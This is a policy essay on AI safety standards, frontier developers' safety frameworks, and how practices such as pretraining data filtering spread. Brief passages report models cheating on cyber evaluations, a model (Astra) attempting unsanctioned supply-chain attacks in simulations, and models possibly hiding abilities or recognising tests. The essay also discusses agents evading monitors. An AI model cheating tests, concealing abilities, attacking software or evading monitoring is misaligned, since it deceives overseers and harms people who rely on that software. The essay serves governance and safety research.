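The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write them, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The Commission refers developers to the Code of Practice instead. Following the Code can help a developer show compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity. The formal European system has produced its first AI standard for companies that sell hiring software and medical devices, but none yet for the models that frontier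 developers train.

### Is the process too slow?

EN 18286 was late, but it was quick for a European standard. Harmonised standards take about six years on average, including three for drafting and reaching consensus, according to a Commission evaluation summarised in the Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025). At that pace, an AI standard finished at the end of 2026 would have been started at the end of 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT.

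On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the law on standardisation to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim results to help show that they comply, and make wider use of specifications from outside the official European bodies. It would also clarify when it may issue "common specifications", its own technical rules for cases where no suitable standard is ready.

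Standards bodies reply that drafters are responsible for only part of the delay. CEN-CENELEC calculated that standards took an average of 1.2 years to go from publication to citation in the Official Journal, and that the Commission accounted for 0.9 years of this. The Commission had cut its share to 0.7 years by 2026. EN 18286 went from adoption to citation in about three months.

Business groups have doubts about some of the remedies. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology manufacturers, opposes penalties for late drafting because experts who volunteer their time might stop taking part. SMEUnited, a federation of small businesses, objects in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal risks reducing small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation, when standards also help them compete.

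A four-year average would still be too slow for AI. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from request to citation, which is faster than the proposed target, but it still missed two deadlines. If a standard named a particular test for dangerous abilities, the test could be obsolete before the committee voted on the standard.

Management-system standards are less affected when models change. A duty to record who approved a release, or to report a serious incident, still makes sense. So formal committees are better suited to writing lasting rules about an organisation's conduct, while developers or government institutes can set specific tests in documents they can revise within weeks. But a quickly written document usually has fewer authors and less outside scrutiny.

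The October 2025 measures involved the same trade-off. The second vote takes months, but it is the last chance for national bodies to reject a text that has changed since the public saw it.

### Who decides, and who can watch?

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. However, private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC write them, not parliaments. This arrangement has caused little controversy for standards on the strength of a bolt or the size of a plug. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, told Euronews (2025) that it is "deeply problematic" for AI, because standards are being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias.

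An engineer's training does not settle such questions. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a job and, judging by past hiring records, 50 people in group A and 30 in group B seem qualified. Software that picks those 80 people selects 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other. Software that selects the same percentage of each group must reject some people who seem qualified or accept some who do not. Which is fairer depends partly on whether the records reflect past discrimination and partly on what one thinks employers owe applicants.

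A committee that chooses one definition of fairness makes a political decision, but if it leaves the choice open, each company makes that decision for itself. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards favors specific standards, calling for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests with objectively verifiable results. A quality-management standard largely avoids this problem by regulating procedures.

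The Commission replies that elected legislators set the essential requirements and that its own officials check whether a standard meets them before citing it. The European Parliament and member states can also object formally to a standard after the Commission cites it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect. These checks protect against a standard that falls short of the law, but they are weaker where the law is vague enough to permit several answers, because the committee's choice among them may pass every check.

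Corporate Europe Observatory examined 143 members of the committee JTC 21 and found that 55 percent represented companies or consultancies, 16 percent came from academia and 9 percent from civil society. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two results may differ partly because a self-employed consultant could count as a business interest in the first and as an independent in the second. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and the platform's list of members shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

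Neither count shows whose wording was adopted. A few well-prepared experts who attend every meeting can have more influence than a larger number who come occasionally. Large companies can afford to send such experts more easily than charities can, and a multinational can place staff on several national committees.

The EU tries to compensate by funding four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for their work on standards in every field, including AI. They cannot vote on the final text, but they have some influence. Small Business Standards led the working group behind EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC states in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed "from the beginning". The environmental organisation seems mainly to follow the AI work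 rather than take part in it.

The Commission also defends the companies' presence because they have much of the technical knowledge and will have to apply the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good argument against banning company experts, but it gives little reason not to publish who employs them.

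**Who can read the text.** National standards bodies sell standards to help pay for their work. DIN charges from €149.80 for the German edition of EN 18286. A large company will hardly notice that price, but it may well deter a job applicant who wants to know what rules a hiring tool follows. The full set of AI standards will cost several times as much. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. Orgalim wants a solution on access that is also "financially viable", since somebody has to replace any income the standards bodies lose.

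The ruling covered finished standards but left open whether the public may also see the agendas, minutes and lists of participants behind them. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pointed this out to the Commission in April 2026. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part. The Commission has argued that it must refuse requests for such papers because publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Without these papers, outsiders cannot establish whether companies weakened a draft or only corrected its mistakes.

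Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. She found no maladministration, according to her office's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve civil society more. But she also made non-binding suggestions for opening up the process, which her office published on 27 November 2026 under the heading *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. The European Parliament and member states could go further when they negotiate the Commission's October proposal, for example by requiring committees to publish their minutes and their members' employers before the Commission may cite a standard.

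## What do frontier developers' safety frameworks require?

No formal standard exists for general-purpose models, so the closest thing to a working standard is the developers' own safety frameworks. Under most of these frameworks, if a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before going further.

### How company policies became the working standard

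METR proposed in 2023 that developers adopt safety frameworks, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The UK government encouraged other developers to publish theirs before the AI safety summit it was about to host, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more did so later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

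Governments then began to refer to these documents in their own rules. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which commits every developer that signs it to having a framework. California's SB 53, passed later that year, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. According to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, the Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers to plan for risks from their own use of a model.

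### What a framework contains

A developer first names the risks it will track. Most frameworks cover AI that helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks or speeds up AI research, but the full lists differ. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

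In nine of the twelve frameworks, the developer then sets capability thresholds for each risk, usually in a sentence describing what a model could help someone do. The wording varies a good deal, even for the same risk. The table paraphrases four thresholds for weapons as they stood in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model helps them do |
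|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with basic technical training | Create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with using the tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | People with low to medium resources | Cause more severe harm than they could be expected to without generative AI |
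| Microsoft, "High" | Experts, or people with moderate skill | Develop a new CBRN threat (experts) or a known one (moderate skill) |

A model could cross one of these thresholds without crossing another. OpenAI's 2021 baseline has a practical advantage because it is fixed. If a company instead compared its model with its rivals' current products, the same ability would look less dangerous every year.

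Nine frameworks specify when or how often the company will test its models, and seven commit it to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Doing so matters because a model can score badly just because the tester gave it poor instructions or no tools.

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to apply safeguards. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include measures to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. All twelve include protections for release, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

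The developer must then judge how much risk remains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this through a chain of numbered claims. On misalignment, for example, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive undetected fault. If they did have one, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the first claim.

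Finally, the developer decides whether to go ahead. Nine frameworks state conditions for withholding a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Most developers also promise to publish some information about their tests and safeguards, but they largely choose how much.

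### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 shows these steps in use. The company's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each risk, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* explains that, for cybersecurity, Critical covers models that can find unknown flaws, build working attacks on them or plan whole attacks on well-defended targets without step-by-step human guidance.

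In early August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, without waiting for a firm answer, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which announced tighter security for its research environments and wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.

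OpenAI continued testing with public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks on software flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, which it described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

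So a model can reach the highest danger level in the framework and still go on sale. OpenAI designed the rule so that the level determines how strong the safeguards must be, and the company can release the model if they are strong enough. The most important word in the rule is "sufficiently", which the framework doesn't quantify. An outsider can check whether OpenAI tested Astra and assigned it the right level much more easily than whether the company should have been satisfied with its safeguards.

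A developer learns that a model has a Critical ability by testing it, so a model under development may have that ability for some time before the strictest rules take effect. OpenAI shortened this delay by tightening controls on Astra when it suspected the model was Critical, about three weeks before it had proof.

### What the EU's Code adds

The Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, as the European Commission notes. Its ten commitments follow roughly the same steps as the companies' frameworks but leave developers less freedom in several places.

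Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must always consider four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They must also look for others. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not manipulation.

The Code also has rules for the thresholds, which it calls systemic risk tiers. Signatories must define them in terms of what models can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that a company always has a plan for more capable models. OpenAI has signed the Code, and Astra has reached the top of OpenAI's scale for cybersecurity, so on a plain reading the company now needs to add a tier. Microsoft's framework may conflict with the requirement that tiers be measurable, because it deliberately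 uses qualitative thresholds on the grounds that they "offer important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

Developers must also keep up with the field. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice, as METR (2025) notes in a sample framework built largely from the Code and SB 53. In principle, the requirement becomes stricter as methods improve, even if the text does not change. But it gives developers little idea of what would be enough, and regulators would have to show where the forefront of research is before they could say a company had fallen behind it.

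Signatories also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, setting out the risks they found and why they consider them acceptable. Under a purely voluntary framework, a company can keep this reasoning private.

### How the frameworks compare with older industries

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

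The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Copying the best of every framework |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

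Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed. None reached 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, the greatest risk the company is willing to accept. A tolerance would combine a probability with a severity, for instance a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand people. The frameworks tend to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" instead. Plans for keeping control of a model that acts against its developers' wishes were also thin, and often only described research the company hoped to do.

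On governance, seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important steps, including pausing development, so a company that promises to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing.

The researchers based these percentages on what companies had written, so a developer's score could be better or worse than its practices deserve. They looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and scoring involved judgement. The criteria follow a scheme that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had published with others, and a different scheme would produce different totals. I'd be wary of reading 34 percent as "a third as safe as an airline". The comparison between companies is more useful, since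 it shows that some have already accepted many of the commitments that others leave out.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford memo, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards such as ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. It does not score the frameworks. Its main criticism is that they often leave out the reasoning that connects a test result to a risk.

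A capability threshold does not measure how likely a harm is. If a test shows that a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the risk also depends on how many people would try, whether they could get past the filters and what else they would need. Two companies with equally capable models could run very different risks if one sells to anybody and the other only to vetted laboratories. Ziosi and colleagues want developers to explain why they chose each threshold and what likelihood and severity of harm it represents. They also want developers to set out in advance the decisions an evaluation could lead to, such as going ahead, strengthening safeguards or withholding the model.

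Some of the companies' frameworks go further than the general standards by providing for outside testing and the reporting of serious incidents. The standards rarely cover outside testing and do not explicitly address incident reporting. They are also abstract, and ISO reviews them only every five years. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the frameworks and the standards by putting the companies' specific thresholds inside the standards' more orderly structure.

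### Risks that arise before release

Many safeguards in the frameworks take effect when a company releases a model, but a model can do harm before then. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to IAPS. Staff may give an internal model access to code and computers that no customer could reach.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), the AI Security Institute argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their models, especially now that risks emerge during development. The institute makes this problem a central priority and calls for new technical practices and controls. It wants to work on these with developers until they are good enough to inform formal standards, but does not seek to make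 them compulsory.

The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a more procedural list the same month, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits.

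| Stage | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare staff to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; limit the activity and shut it down |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | Work with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

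The item about protecting the monitors is easy to overlook, but monitoring software that an agent can switch off or evade gives a company false confidence.

OpenAI would go further by requiring a safety check during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. The company was still working on a framework to turn them into settled rules.

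### Is it too early to write a standard?

A sceptic could object that all this is premature, because a sound standard requires good measurement. The Frontier Model Forum itself describes the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature". The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that an agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power, so whether a model passes a threshold may depend on how much it is allowed. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench can't show how far the model's abilities extend beyond the test.

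Companies also define their own terms, as the weapons thresholds show. If a committee made one company's wording and today's tests the standard, it might lock in a mistake and create false confidence.

This objection is a good reason not to fix a particular test or pass mark for years, but a much weaker reason to have no standard at all, because much of what the frameworks lack has little to do with measurement. A company doesn't need better science to appoint a risk officer, set up an internal audit or write down who can stop a release. In the SaferAI study, the median trailed the best existing practice by 55 percentage points for governance but only 22 for risk analysis. The objection is strongest for risk analysis, where even the best combined score was only 39 percent.

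One way to handle the parts that do depend on immature science is to revise the text often. Three new versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and the company published a marked-up copy of the changes with each. Version 3.4 was still current in early December. Anthropic also plans a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). However, a company that can revise its rules this quickly can also relax them within a few weeks, and a marked-up copy doesn't show whether the reason for a change was good.

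Another answer is to require a safety case instead of a particular test. The AI Security Institute defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. The developer has to choose its evidence and defend it, so the standard can stay the same while the tests change.

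As models improve, developers become less able to argue that their models are safe because they lack dangerous abilities. OpenAI can no longer argue this about Astra and cyberattacks, so its safety case has to rely on its safeguards and the model's behaviour, both of which are harder to demonstrate than a low test score. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In its risk report, which is structured much like a safety case, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. A safety case makes such weaknesses visible, but someone competent still has to review it and be free to reject it.

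Standards can also improve as developers and testers publish what they find. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of developing an internal method for getting past its own chemical and biological safeguards that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met the goal in October, nearly three months before the deadline. Anthropic judged the result itself, but another developer could now adopt the same benchmark, and a standards committee could ask for it.

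Outside findings can show that a rule measures the wrong thing. On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. OpenAI's cyber threshold is based on what a model is able to do, so it does not cover a tendency to attempt such attacks unasked. The Code allows developers to include such tendencies when they define their risk tiers, but does not require it.

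## How do safety practices spread from one developer to another?

A developer that finds a better safeguard protects only its own users until other developers hear about it and learn enough to reproduce it. They might read about it in a paper, find it built into testing software, hire someone who has implemented it, or have a customer who insists on it. Some of these channels convey the complete method, while others reveal little more than its existence.

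### The main channels

Anyone can read research papers and model cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The most useful ones include code and data, so another team can repeat the work without guessing at the details.

Shared software can spread a practice more faithfully than a document can, because users get the practice along with the tool. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for setting up and scoring tests of AI models and keeping detailed logs. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the evaluation group Apollo Research gave up its own testing framework after trying Inspect for three months, partly because Inspect had secure sandboxes that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a platform built on Inspect. In 2026 the institute added the Engineering Playbook, which explains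 the surrounding infrastructure, including how to match containment to the risk of a test and keep an auditable record of calls to a model.

The institute names only evaluators and government bodies as adopters, which doesn't show that any developer changed its internal tests. Even good tools leave the difficult decisions to their users. The institute already had Inspect when its own cyber tests went wrong in July 2026, but it had decided to allow internet access.

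Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* draws on members' published information and on discussions with their security experts. It recommends, for example, giving staff only the access they need and requiring at least two administrators to cooperate on critical tasks. Most of its advice comes from ordinary cybersecurity, so large members probably learned little from it, but a new developer could use it as a checklist.

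The Forum's members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information privately about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't see how much they have shared. Members score higher than other companies on keeping voluntary commitments, but that may be because more careful companies are more likely to join.

Governments also write down agreed practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began with a list of points of agreement and open questions, which it announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) gives more detailed instructions. Evaluators should define what a test is meant to measure before running it, watch for benchmarks that no longer separate the best models,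 and compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample of answers. If they adjust the prompts between runs, they should record each change and its effect.

The network wrote this guidance for outside evaluators, so it reaches developers mainly when such an evaluator tests their models. It is also too new to have had much visible effect. Members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

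Staff who change employers bring unwritten knowledge with them, such as which approaches failed. California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Training from human feedback is one method that moved with researchers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later co-founded Anthropic, which used the method to train Claude. But Anthropic could also have learned it from the paper, so it is hard to say how much their move contributed.

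Customers and insurers can spread a practice by requiring it of the companies they buy from or insure. Anthropic did this as a customer when it required outside testers to adopt its containment practices. In cybersecurity, many insurers responded to heavy ransomware losses around 2020 by covering only companies that used multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone. There is little public evidence of insurers making similar demands of frontier developers.

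### Data filtering, from research to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Data filtering means removing material from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. The method matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can quickly undo the training that makes such a model refuse dangerous requests, but it is harder for them to teach it the missing knowledge.

Companies were working on filtering before the best-known research on it appeared. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025) lists it among the measures that members were using or studying. The report warns that much dangerous knowledge also has good uses, such as developing vaccines or defending computers, and that a model might piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material. OpenAI stated in the model card for its open-weight model that it had reused existing CBRN filters, according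 to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025).

Developers of specialised biology models had also arrived at filtering their pretraining data, which *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls their "safeguard of choice". The makers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

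In August 2025, a team from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the AI Security Institute published *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for filtering training data in enough detail for others to copy. The team wanted to remove biology that could serve as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 relevant documents, then used a program to flag any document in the training data that contained at least two of those terms. Roughly 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two and were kept. In the full version of the filter, a small AI classifier read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. In the strictest version, the team removed every flagged document without using the classifier.

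The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. To see whether an attacker could put the knowledge back, they trained the filtered models further on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo earlier safeguards.

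A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues added a second safeguard that helped with this, but none of their defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information this way.

Anthropic published its own experiment on 19 August. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Anthropic also reported a failed variation, which could save another team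 the expense of trying it. The classifier that did best on artificial examples was too expensive to run on everything, so the researchers used it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained with this extra step scored slightly higher on the harmful-knowledge test than one trained with no filtering.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026) cites the work of O'Brien and colleagues and refines the idea by examining the filtering of individual tokens instead of whole documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

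When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it reported that it had limited the model's hacking ability by filtering cyber-related data out of the training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

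In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model received a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and run code of its choice. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. Moonshot's filtering reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so the new model still scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3.

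One likely reason is that attackers and defenders need much the same skills, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem for filtering. Another is that the filtering came too late to remove what the model had already learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Maier explains that Moonshot removed data from the reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a later stage that uses selected data.

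### Copying or coincidence?

A developer's own statement is the best evidence of copying. OpenAI's model card includes one, though it covers only reuse within the company. Citations, shared code and identical wording also help. Matching text, for example, can show where other US states have copied California's AI law. Similar timing and results are much weaker evidence, because two teams may have read the same earlier work, faced the same pressure, or thought of the same obvious solution.

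Anthropic's experiment was probably done in parallel with the other team's study. Chen and colleagues call that study "concurrent", and both teams had to train models from scratch before publishing in the same month. O'Brien welcomed the similar findings in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. Parallel work gives anyone deciding whether to adopt filtering stronger evidence than copying would have, because two groups with different data and classifiers both found that it worked.

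There is little evidence that Moonshot copied anyone. The research was public for more than a year before K3.1 Pro and has the same central idea as Moonshot's method. But Moonshot filtered material on a different subject at a different stage, and neither Baptista nor Maier reports that it drew on the earlier papers. In Maier's account, the company noticed that hacking ability rose as training continued and traced this to security material in its own data. Moonshot could have learned of filtering from the research and then confirmed that it was needed, or it could have developed the idea independently. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools only a week before the announcement, probably too late to have prompted a change in training.

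A shared label can also make a practice seem more widespread than it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a section on "safety pretraining data filtering", but the steps it lists mainly remove duplicates, sexual content and personal data. The developers leave filters for specific harms to future work. A survey that asked companies whether they filter training data for safety would count Beam alongside Anthropic's experiment.

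### How far have Chinese developers gone?

In December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks, none of them Chinese. Since then, Chinese developers have written and tested comparable practices, but there is limited evidence that they apply them routinely.

The most detailed document is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which the developer Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. It adapts a more general framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and follows much the same steps as the American companies' policies. It uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings.

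The main difference concerns what happens after release. Many Western safeguards depend on the developer being able to monitor users, block accounts or withdraw a model, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want open-weight developers to act at lower capability levels than closed ones. They recommend filtering training data. They also thank Stephen Casper, who co-led the *Deep Ignorance* study, for feedback, which is direct evidence of contact between the Chinese writers and the Western researchers. The framework leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.

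Moonshot's rule is looser. The company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Maier reports the company's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limit rises whenever an American company releases a better hacking model. It also does not account for the fact that developers can monitor and withdraw closed models, while nobody can recall open weights. Moonshot counters that open models help defenders inspect old software that gets little attention.

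Moonshot's earlier practice looks less favourable in outside tests. NIST reports that when British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. It was well behind the best US models at attacking a simulated company network, completing an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the US models.

Staff from other Chinese companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, contributed to the World Internet Conference's guidance, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), as did experts from SaferAI and the British Standards Institution. The guidance calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment and for thresholds set in advance, much as Western frameworks do. But it states that it doesn't represent any institution's position, so it isn't evidence of what these companies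 do with their own models.

### What gets in the way

Trade secrecy can slow the spread of data filtering. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that companies avoid revealing how they pretrain models because of competition and copyright concerns. Model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much computing power this took, so other developers can't judge whether filtering is worth the computing power. Publishing those two figures would reveal little about the data. Maier suggests asking other developers for a comparison like the one Moonshot published, with and without filtering. If even that is too sensitive, developers could give the details to a regulator in confidence, as signatories do when they send model reports to the EU's AI Office.

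American and European competition law forbids competitors from jointly restricting output or coordinating certain business decisions. Two developers can usually tell each other how a filter works. But if they also agree to delay their next models until both have installed it, customers temporarily have fewer models to choose from, and an authority might suspect that safety is a pretext. Companies unsure what the law allows may prefer to share nothing.

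US cybersecurity policy shows how governments could reduce the legal risk of sharing safety information between AI developers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law, and Congress added legal protection for it the following year. A similar rule for AI could cover test methods, incidents and safeguards but exclude prices and customers. An agreement to delay releases would need more explicit permission, because it directly affects what customers can buy.

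**Dangerous findings.** A full description of what a developer filters out of training data to keep a model from learning dangerous biology could show an attacker what to study. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* explains that the researchers could be relatively open because they filtered stand-in knowledge that was not itself dangerous. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute recommends explaining the purpose and methods of a test clearly. As UK AISI summarises the advice, evaluators may still withhold CBRN and cyber datasets and details of how they got past a model's safeguards. Frontier Model Forum members can exchange information privately, but this leaves out non-members, including Moonshot and Z.AI. A government institute that tests models from both members and non-members could pass on a warning without publishing it.

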